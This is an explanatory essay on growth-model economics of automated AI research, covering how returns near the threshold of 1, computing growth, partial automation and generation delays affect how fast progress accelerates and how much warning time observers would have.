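# Near-critical returns to AI research and the warning time they would give

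## The research feedback loop and its threshold

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. AI systems now write most of the code inside these companies, and research staff hand over core tasks to teams of them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). This creates a loop in which better AI systems supply more research labour, which produces better AI systems. Economists and AI researchers want to know whether the loop can make progress accelerate without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing. In the standard model, the answer depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r. Progress speeds up by itself if r is above a threshold of 1 and fades if r is below it.

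If AI research only just sustains its own acceleration, would the world get a long warning before progress became too fast to handle, and could anyone recognise that warning while it lasted? Returns this close to the threshold are plausible. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled two kinds of AI progress that must both yield returns above 1 for the loop to accelerate, and estimated the weaker return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Below, "near-critical" means values of r between about 0.9 and 1.1.

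### From the loop to an equation

Let A stand for the software level: how much AI performance a fixed amount of computing yields. It rises as researchers find better algorithms, prepare better data and improve training methods. Let E stand for research effort, the effective amount of research labour at work. Leaving aside a constant that only sets the units, the usual growth equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

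Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress, meaning the proportional growth rate of the software level:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research effort at one time. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling it raises the pace by only about 41%, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software level rises. If β = 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of the software level halves the pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the losses from parallel work the stepping-on-toes effect and the growing difficulty of finding ideas the fishing-out effect.

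The equation comes from the economics of growth. Earlier models had implied that a larger research workforce would permanently raise the growth rate. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that data from industrialised economies contradict this "scale effect", and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on population growth instead. Bloom, Jones and colleagues later found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling across industries, products and firms, which fits the view that new ideas are becoming harder to find. By the time of their study, maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density known as Moore's Law required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

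With a fixed human workforce, any positive β makes the pace fall, and only a growing workforce can hold it steady. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites a value of r from Bloom and colleagues of just 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. The economy still grew because the number of researchers kept rising for reasons other than the research itself. An r of 1 is a threshold only when research increases the supply of researchers.

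Full automation supplies that link. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing. When the software level doubles, the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation for the pace gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each rise in A now raises the pace by adding labour, with strength λ, and lowers it by making new ideas harder to find, with strength β. The pace rises if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. On a steady growth path, r is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, one doubling of the software level provides one doubling of effort. The pace rises if that effort produces 1.2 further doublings of the software level, and falls if it produces 0.8.

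The argument depends heavily on the step E = kA, which Chan and colleagues defend for two cases. If better software only makes AI systems cheaper to run at a given ability, proportionality follows directly, since halving the running cost allows twice as many automated researchers. If better software only makes the systems more able, the step requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to the gain, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort by the number of researchers, because the standard model then implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo one exceptional AI researcher, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli's alternative keeps the threshold at 1 but applies it separately to efficiency (research output per unit of computing) and to capability (the share of research tasks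 that AI systems can do at all), and the lower of the two returns decides the outcome.

Epoch AI notes that the simple model treats thinking as the only input to research, which leaves out the computing used in experiments. If experiments need a lot of computing, and better software does little to reduce that need, the equation overstates the feedback. When computing is fixed, r must therefore measure the returns to labour alone. Bloom and colleagues measured research inputs in dollars, which buy equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that a labour-only r is lower than one that counts every input.

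### Below, at and above the threshold

The three regimes are easiest to see with β = 1 and a first doubling of the software level that takes six months.

Below the threshold, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the growth in labour, so progress never stops but its pace falls towards zero. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes eight and a half months and the tenth takes more than eleven years.

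At r = 1 the two forces cancel and every doubling takes six months, so the growth rate stays constant. The loop sustains this exponential progress without any additional people or chips, which has not happened with any ordinary technology. Economists call this case a knife-edge because even a tiny change in either exponent moves the system into one of the other regimes.

Above the threshold, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 1.5, the first takes six months, the second a little over four and the third three. These intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into about twenty and a half months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the usual reading is that the model stops describing reality before then. Chan and colleagues note that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1.

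The threshold stays sharp when progress is random, at least in one model built to test this. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random moments. The software level is still certain to reach infinity in finite time when r is above 1, and it never does when r is 1 or less. Randomness turns the single date into a spread of possible dates.

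Below, r always means λ/β, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent of A after automation, 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1 and they are equal when β = 1. But with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

People who discuss the loop often conflate full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Writers also use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. A research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists some who apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others who reserve it for faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid it as a technical term and define each underlying idea separately.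 The right-hand column translates their definitions into the growth equation.

| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues | In the growth equation |
|---|---|---|
| R&D automatability | AI systems can make technological improvements on their own, at least equal to those of human researchers and at equal cost | E = kA becomes possible; r can have any value |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to accelerate AI progress with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs | r is above 1 |
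| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | r stays above 1 without end |

Even if AI could do the research, regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. Automating the research might not accelerate progress either, because new ideas getting harder to find or a bottleneck elsewhere in the loop can offset the gains. Cunningham and colleagues therefore disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

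Automation would probably bring a jump in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, a single leading developer's computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. This speed-up happens only once, and with r below 1 it starts to decay immediately, although progress could look spectacular for some time.

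Acceleration can also come before full automation. In Tadepalli's model, human researchers always keep some tasks, but the loop can still accelerate by itself if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough and automated research becomes efficient fast enough. If only the efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, and if only the range of automated tasks widens, a fixed stock of computing is spread over more and more of them.

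The distinction between acceleration and explosion matters most near the threshold. With r fixed at 1.01, the growth equation meets the strict definition of an intelligence explosion, although in the example above the infinite point would be some seventy years away. Conversely, Ord describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, and such growth could overwhelm institutions just as thoroughly. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the more practical meaning used by Chan and colleagues, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A software-driven explosion in this sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, but that acceleration may be too slow to produce one or may end too early. Cunningham and colleagues expect some "growth spurts", in which AI systems speed up one part of the work until another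 part, or a natural ceiling, limits further progress.

### How long a warning lasts and how clear it is

Warning time is the interval between a signal that observers can trust and the point at which progress is too fast to respond to. That point comes earlier for responses that take longer to prepare. Li and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages that Chan and colleagues took from earlier estimates, and with improvements that each double the software level. Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be in place, with 95% probability, before the model's infinite point. It then has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency currently doubles roughly every 4.5 months from software improvements alone. If AI systems took over all research today with those returns,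 it would already be too late to start a twelve-month response and have a 95% chance of finishing in time. Li and colleagues state that their figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the parameters are known, which they are not.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More computing, money or staff can produce fast progress while the loop remains too weak to accelerate, and a loop just past the threshold may amplify too slowly to stand out. Burtsev's model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Close to the threshold, an extra improvement amplifies at a rate proportional to this number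 minus 1, so the rate passes smoothly through zero as the loop crosses the threshold.

If r is only slightly above 1, it may therefore take many years for progress to become unmanageable, but the acceleration is also hard to detect. With β = 1 and a first doubling of six months, as before, the pace after five doublings (about two and a half years) has fallen by 7% if r = 0.98 and risen by 7% if r = 1.02. An extra purchase of chips or a new group of researchers could easily hide a difference of that size. Observers can wait for the gap to widen, but waiting reduces the warning time, which begins only once they can trust what they see.

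## How slowly progress accelerates just above the threshold

How long observers can safely wait depends on how quickly progress accelerates. The growth equation gives the exact acceleration for the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research, computing stays fixed, and λ and β are constant.

### The path of the pace over time

Let φ (phi) stand for λ − β, the net strength of the feedback, and let g stand for the pace of progress. Under full automation the pace is proportional to the software level raised to the power φ. The software level grows at the rate g, so the pace grows at φ times that rate:

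$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = \varphi g$$

If the pace starts at g₀, the solution is

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1-\varphi g_0 t}$$

The pace doubles by time 1/(2φg₀), when the denominator reaches one half, and rises tenfold by 0.9/(φg₀), when the denominator reaches one tenth. The equation breaks down at 1/(φg₀), where the denominator is zero and the pace would be infinite.

The pace therefore doubles only after half the time to breakdown has passed, and rises tenfold only after nine tenths has passed. This is true for every positive φ. Weaker feedback lengthens the time to breakdown without changing the shape of the path, so even a slow acceleration looks undramatic for most of that time, and most of the growth comes near the end.

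On this path, the time that the software level takes to double shrinks linearly, by about 0.69φ months per month. A doubling time of 4.5 months shrinks by more than three months in the first year if φ = 0.4, but by less than two weeks if φ = 0.05.

### A published case far from the threshold

Chan and colleagues worked through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives φ = 0.39 and r of about 1.39. Each doubling of the software level raises the pace by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine. Starting from the current doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

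According to the formula, the pace doubles after nine and a half months. The formula breaks down after nineteen months, less than two months after the pace has increased tenfold. A government that waited for the pace to double before starting a twelve-month response would not finish in time.

The speed of this example depends heavily on λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace about 2.6-fold, which would mean that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. The usual assumption, which Ord states, is that λ is at most 1. If λ is lowered to 0.6 while r stays at 1.39, φ falls to about 0.17 and the pace reaches tenfold after about three years instead of one and a half.

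Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested this kind of model on growth rates of a few percent a year. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the software level rises more than sixfold a year, so even the starting growth rate is far outside that range.

### Moving closer to the threshold

The next table applies the formula with β = 1 and a software level that initially doubles every 4.5 months. The figures are calculated from the formula and are not published forecasts.

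| r | Software doublings needed to double the pace | Pace doubles after | Pace rises tenfold after | Equation breaks down after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1.35 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.1 | 10 | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 20 | 5.4 years | 9.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 1.01 | 100 | 27 years | 49 years | 54 years |

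Progress in the first row is slightly faster than in the published example, mainly because Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes a full 4.5 months, even though the pace is already rising during it. This difference disappears close to the threshold.

Each doubling of the software level multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power φ, so the pace doubles after 1/φ software doublings. With β = 1, φ equals r − 1, so this takes 1/(r − 1) software doublings. Halving r − 1, the distance to the threshold, therefore doubles the number of software doublings needed.

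Progress can be fast even when it accelerates slowly. At r = 1.1, the software level rises about a thousandfold before the pace of progress doubles. At r = 1.05, it rises about a millionfold, so AI systems would become vastly more efficient during the five years the pace takes to double. At r = 1.01, the software level would have to rise by a factor of 10³⁰, and falling returns near the limits of software would almost certainly end the acceleration first.

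All the times in the table also depend on the starting pace, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training in small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The lowest estimate for the first stage of training at the scale of the largest models is 2.5-fold a year. At r = 1.05, the pace would double after about 25 years if efficiency initially grew 1.5-fold a year, after about eleven years if it grew 2.5-fold, and after a little over four years if it grew tenfold.

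The speed also depends on β. Doubling the pace takes 1/(β(r − 1)) software doublings, so a lower β makes the acceleration slower at the same r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a median r of 1.2 in its simulations. It also assumes that duplicated work lowers the exponent on labour to 0.6, and that labour and computing for experiments each account for half of software progress. In the notation used here, λ is then 0.3 and β is 0.25. If r stayed at 1.2, the pace would need 20 software doublings to double, as many as at r = 1.05 in the table, where β is 1.

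The difference φ therefore measures slowness better than r does. Observers can estimate r from past research to tell which side of the threshold the loop is on, but they also need λ or β to work out how much time they have.

For the first few years, it matters little which side of the threshold the loop is on. Ord compares two cases, one in which the rate of improvement rises as the software level, A, to the power 0.999, and one in which the power is 1.001. In the first case, A increases for ever as roughly the thousandth power of time, and in the second it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls the behaviour near such borders "exquisitely sensitive" to fine differences, but if both cases started from today's pace, their paces would still be within 4% of each other after ten years, and the second would take more than five hundred years to reach infinity. A measurement that cannot separate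 these two cases therefore loses little of practical value, provided that nothing else is changing the pace.

### A jump in the pace when automation arrives

The table starts from today's pace and leaves out the one-off jump that full automation would probably bring. If this jump makes progress f times faster, it multiplies g₀ by f and divides every time in the table by f. Forethought reports the same behaviour in its simulations, where doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole process run twice as fast.

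To estimate this speed-up, Forethought defined full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which raises total research labour 900-fold. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers had guessed the speed-up under the same definition. Their answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from twofold to twentyfold, with a geometric mean of five. Forethought converted this to tenfold for software, assuming that software accounts for half of AI progress. When the researchers were asked about separate sources of speed-up, their answers implied 28-fold.

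Two other approaches gave figures in between. Researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, and *AI 2027* derived a 21-fold speed-up from their estimate. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought then chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. These figures rest on expert guesses and a simple model, since nobody has yet observed a laboratory in which AI systems do all the research.

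The next table shows how long the pace would take to double after the jump, again with β = 1 and fixed computing.

| r | No speed-up | Twofold speed-up | Eightfold speed-up | 32-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.7 years | 16 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1.05 | 5.4 years | 2.7 years | 8 months | 2 months |
| 1.01 | 27 years | 13.5 years | 3.4 years | 10 months |

With the median speed-up and r = 1.05, progress would already be eight times as fast as today, and its pace would double again in about eight months. At r = 1.1, the equation would break down within about the same eight months.

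At exactly r = 1, progress does not accelerate further, but the jump alone delivers eight years of software progress every year. On Forethought's assumption that software accounts for half of all AI progress, this equals four years of overall progress at recent rates, even though computing power stays fixed. A large enough jump could therefore come close to an intelligence explosion without any self-sustaining acceleration. Ord similarly argues that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress each year and many of the same dangers.

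Software progress can be rapid for a while even when returns are slightly below the threshold. At r = 0.9, an eightfold jump in the pace of progress starts to decay at once, but the first year still brings almost five years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

The eight-month figure needs correcting because it combines assumptions that do not fit together well. In the growth equation, multiplying research labour by some factor multiplies the pace of progress by that factor to the power λ. With λ close to 1, as in the table, 900 times the labour would make progress roughly 900 times as fast. An eightfold speed-up implies a λ close to 0.3, which agrees with Forethought's median. But with λ = 0.3 and r = 1.05, φ is only about 0.014, and the pace takes about two years and four months to double after the eightfold jump. If extra labour helps research only weakly, both the jump and the acceleration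 after it are smaller, but the eightfold median is probably too low if extra labour helps strongly.

The jump may also be gradual. In one variant of Forethought's simulation, AI systems initially add 10% to the pace of software progress, and this contribution grows steadily over five years until automation is complete. Along the median path, the pace would double in under a year even with r = 1. Observers would see a clear acceleration, but it would come from the spread of automation and stop when automation was complete. They could not infer from the acceleration alone that the loop was above the threshold. The spread of automation could still give them useful notice of a fast period, because the pace would be high once automation was complete, whether or not it kept rising.

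### Acceleration below the threshold when computing grows

The second complication is that Forethought's simulations hold computing power fixed after full automation, an assumption Forethought calls conservative. In practice, companies keep adding chips, and more chips can run more automated researchers.

The effect follows from an equation in the work of Cunningham and colleagues. They show that the growth rate of the pace equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, minus β times the pace. Under full automation, research effort grows both with the software level, at the rate g, and with computing, at a rate that can be called κ (kappa). Substituting g + κ for the growth of effort gives

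$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = (\lambda-\beta)g + \lambda\kappa$$

The first term is the feedback from before. The second is new, and it is positive even when the loop is below the threshold.

This example uses λ = 0.9 and β = 1, so r = 0.9, and assumes that computing grows 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth in the total stock of AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Starting from today's pace, with no initial speed-up, progress would be twice as fast after about 15 months. Its pace would then rise more slowly and level off at about 4.5 times today's, with the software level by then doubling about once a month.

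In this case, each software improvement adds too little labour to offset the growing difficulty of research, and additional chips make up the shortfall. The acceleration is therefore not self-sustaining, even if it looks fast.

The pace settles where the two terms cancel. When r is below 1, this happens at

$$g_{\infty} = \frac{r}{1-r}\,\kappa$$

At r = 0.9 the software level eventually grows nine times as fast as computing, and at r = 0.5 the two grow equally fast. The formula also gives the minimum r at which growing computing still accelerates progress. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, progress speeds up from its present pace when r is above about two thirds. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, an r slightly above 0.6 is enough. These minimums apply to full automation and assume that automated researchers get a proportional share of the extra computing.

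The same growth in computing changes the forecasts above the threshold even more. The table again uses β = 1 and no initial speed-up.

| r | With fixed computing | Time for the pace to double with computing up 2.5-fold a year | Later course if computing keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pace falls | 15 months | Levels off near 4.5 times its start |
| 1 | Pace stays constant | 9 months | Doubles every 9 months |
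| 1.05 | Pace doubles after 5.4 years | 7.6 months | Equation breaks down after 2.5 years |
| 1.1 | Pace doubles after 2.7 years | 6.5 months | Equation breaks down after 1.9 years |

At r = 1.05, growth in computing initially contributes about ten times as much as the feedback to the rise in the pace of progress. This brings the breakdown point forward from almost eleven years away to two and a half. An observer who saw the pace double within a year would learn a good deal about the growth of computing, but much less about whether r was above 1.

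The cause of the acceleration determines whether a limit on new computing would stop it. If r is 0.9 and computing stops growing after the pace has levelled off, the pace begins to fall immediately and halves in about 14 or 15 months. If r is 1.1, the limit only weakens the acceleration. The pace continues to rise on the existing chips, and it rises faster than it would have at the start because it is already higher.

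An initial jump in the pace of progress can overshoot the level that growth in computing can sustain. At r = 0.9, computing that grows 2.5-fold a year can sustain about 4.5 times today's pace, whatever the size of the jump, so the pace would fall after an eightfold jump. At r = 0.95, the same growth can sustain more than nine times today's pace, and progress would keep accelerating gently after an eightfold jump.

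The computing available to automated researchers can also grow faster than a company's total number of chips, because the company can move computing from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold over six months. Such a shift adds to research effort much faster than new data centres can, but it must end when there is no more computing to move. Before full automation, hiring has a similar effect, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow roughly two- to threefold a year.

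Computing is less clearly an outside input, because better AI systems earn revenue and attract investors, and the money buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a wider model, where the threshold applies to the combined strength of the software loop and the loops that run through spending on computing and data. A software loop with a strength of 0.9 would then need only a little more than 0.1 from the others for acceleration to sustain itself. However, they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, and they note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. For the next few years it is reasonable to treat most growth in computing as an outside input, but this will become harder to justify if revenue pays for a larger share of the chips.

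### What a slow acceleration requires

Suppose "slow" means that the pace takes at least five years to double. If computing is fixed and progress starts at today's pace, with no initial speed-up, φ can be as high as 0.054. With an initial twofold speed-up, the bottom of Forethought's range, φ must be below about 0.027. With the median eightfold speed-up, it must be below 0.007, so if β = 1, r must be within one percent of the threshold. A lower β lets r be further from the threshold, so a weak response to extra research labour is the most favourable circumstance for slow acceleration.

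The condition on computing is harder to meet. For the pace of progress to take five years to double at r = 1 and λ = 1, computing for automated research could grow by no more than about 15% a year. The stock of AI chips has recently grown by about 230% a year. A slow acceleration is therefore plausible only if computing has almost stopped growing, or if extra computing does little for research because something else limits it.

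An acceleration could continue or fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit future computing, and that a government could limit it deliberately. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of them list shortages of data, computing and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

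## When the feedback strengthens over time or acts with a delay

The simple growth equation holds r constant and assumes that every software improvement immediately adds research labour. In practice, AI systems take over research a few tasks at a time, which gradually strengthens the loop. Each new system also takes time to build and deploy, which slows the loop. Weak feedback today may therefore become strong later, and a loop well above the threshold may still accelerate slowly.

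### Partial automation

Suppose that doubling the amount of AI labour multiplies total research effort by 2 to the power s, while a fixed human workforce supplies the rest. The exponent s measures the share of the work that AI systems carry, from 0 (none) to 1 (full automation). The pace of progress is then proportional to

$$A^{s\lambda-\beta}$$

The effective r at any moment is s times its value under full automation. If that value is 1.4, the loop crosses the threshold when s reaches about 71%.

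Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect in a more general form. They break each feedback loop into links, measure each link by the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the links to get the strength of the loop. The link from AI capability to research productivity strengthens as AI systems do more of the work. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI performance on many tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and there are signs that this gain is rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an effective r of about 0.6, although Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough. On the same scale, the near-critical range runs only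 from 13.5% to 16.5%.

### A model of the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models partial automation across the economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps the others, as when better software helps design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, also by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, this means that a dollar spent on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

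Checking this condition requires labour's current share of income, the rate at which returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Davidson and colleagues took the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models. With those values, growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. Because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

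The effects of automation are small at first and then increase steeply. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating another five percentage points removes any upper limit on it. Below the threshold, the pace that growing computing can sustain also rises more steeply as r increases. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.67 doubles that pace, and the much smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles it too. Modest early gains are therefore weak evidence that the loop will stay weak, because a loop on its way to the threshold would also produce them.

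The time to an explosion varies just as widely. Davidson and colleagues write that, just above the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge to infinity. In a simple simulation they ran, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output diverges within six years.

The 13% figure is less reliable than the steepening. It depends on the assumption that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest, and Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. With bottlenecks, adding more AI labour to the same tasks helps less and less, so s falls between waves of automation. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, much as Tadepalli found for AI research alone. If the two effects roughly balance, the loop could stay near the threshold or cross it several times.

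### How long the loop stays near the threshold

Without such a balance, the loop passes through the near-critical range at a speed that depends on how quickly automation spreads. If r is 1.4 under full automation, the effective r lies between 0.9 and 1.1 while s rises from 64% to 79%. This takes less than nine months if s rises steadily from zero to one over five years, and almost three years if it does so over twenty. The loop stays near-critical permanently only if r under full automation is close to 1, or if automation stalls while the effective r is in that range.

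In the five-year case with β = 1, the software level doubles every 4.5 months when the effective r is 0.9. At first the feedback is slightly too weak to sustain this pace, which falls by about 3% before the loop reaches the threshold. By the time r is 1.1, the pace has only returned to its earlier value. The pace then doubles over the next thirteen months, as automation becomes complete, and doubles again about four months later.

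These figures leave out extra chips and the direct boost from newly automated tasks, which can raise the pace on either side of the threshold. Even if observers measured r perfectly and found it at the threshold, they could wrongly expect the loop to just sustain a constant pace, when the pace would double within about seventeen months.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

With a fixed r above 1, the growth equation always leads to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. Let the software level grow at the rate f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

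$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the integral is finite, the software level reaches infinity at that date. If f(A) is A log A, the integral is infinite, and the solution is

$$A(t) = A_0^{e^t}$$

This growth eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. The pace of progress is log A, which doubles at regular intervals. With a fixed r above 1 and no delay, by contrast, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. Growth also stays finite when r = 1 and computing grows steadily, in which case the pace doubles every nine months.

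In Ord's example of how A log A could arise in research, A is the number of AI researchers. Each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, so total progress is proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily upset this relationship. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 also brings back the singularity. Growth of this kind is therefore possible in a model without delay, but it needs rather special conditions.

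### Steps of finite length

Those conditions become much less special once the loop takes time. An AI system has to exist before it can help to build its successor, so capability rises in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth trip, then

$$A_{n+1}=A_n+f(A_n), \qquad t_n=T_1+T_2+\dots+T_n$$

Each step adds a finite amount, so the software level can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps happen before then. A singularity is therefore impossible if the generation time has a lower limit above zero, however much each step adds. For example, if f(A) = A², the continuous equation has a singularity, but the version with equal steps produces only doubly exponential growth, like the continuous equation with f(A) = A log A.

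Even if generation times shrink towards zero, they may shrink too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit. If they start at one year and halve each time, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord's theorem states that the software level reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

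Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares a loop in which A is multiplied by 2 to the power A at every step with one in which the nth step adds only 1/n to A. If the generation time shrinks as 1/n in the first loop, A never reaches infinity at a finite date, despite its fast growth. In the second loop, A does reach infinity at a finite date if the generation time shrinks as 1/n to the power 1.01, even though each gain is small.

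In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they need only one year for the next doubling, because they run on the faster machines, and six months for the one after. If the intervals keep halving, speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord points out that research gets harder and new generations of chips take time to produce, so the intervals could not keep halving.

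He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a new way to print circuits on chips. Improving a model's main training stage takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that connects it to tools and organises its work) within seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly.

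One cannot tell from doubling times whether the generation time is shrinking. If the software level rises tenfold in one six-month generation and a hundredfold in the next, its doubling time halves even though each generation still takes six months.

### How delay changes the speed near the threshold

A singularity is a mathematical limit, but delay also matters over ordinary planning periods. Suppose AI systems do all the research, computing is fixed, and the labour available today depends on the software level one generation time ago. If T is a fixed generation time, the growth equation gives

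$$\frac{1}{g(t)}\frac{dg(t)}{dt}=\lambda g(t-T)-\beta g(t)$$

The first term is the growth in research labour, which now reflects the pace of progress one generation earlier. The second is the rising difficulty of ideas, which takes effect immediately.

With r = 1.05, β = 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace doubles after 5.4 years if there is no delay. A three-month delay lengthens this to about nine years, and a six-month delay to about twelve and a half. At r = 1.4, a six-month delay lengthens the time from eight months to about nineteen. These calculations are illustrative, since real research combines many loops of different lengths.

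With a fixed delay, the pace can rise by at most a factor of r in each generation, and the increase approaches that limit once the software level grows many times over within a generation. At r = 1.05, the pace takes at least fourteen generations to double, or seven years if each lasts six months. Shorter generations allow faster acceleration at the same r.

### The first nuclear reactor

A nuclear chain reaction combines a multiplication factor with a generation time in the same way. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the factor k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. When k is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* how the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team first achieved this in Chicago in December 1942. With k at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled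 every two minutes. Doubling at 0.06% per generation takes about 1,155 generations, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost as soon as an atom splits. About 0.6% appear later, when short-lived products of the split break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the rate at which they arrived limited its growth. Yudkowsky writes that if prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

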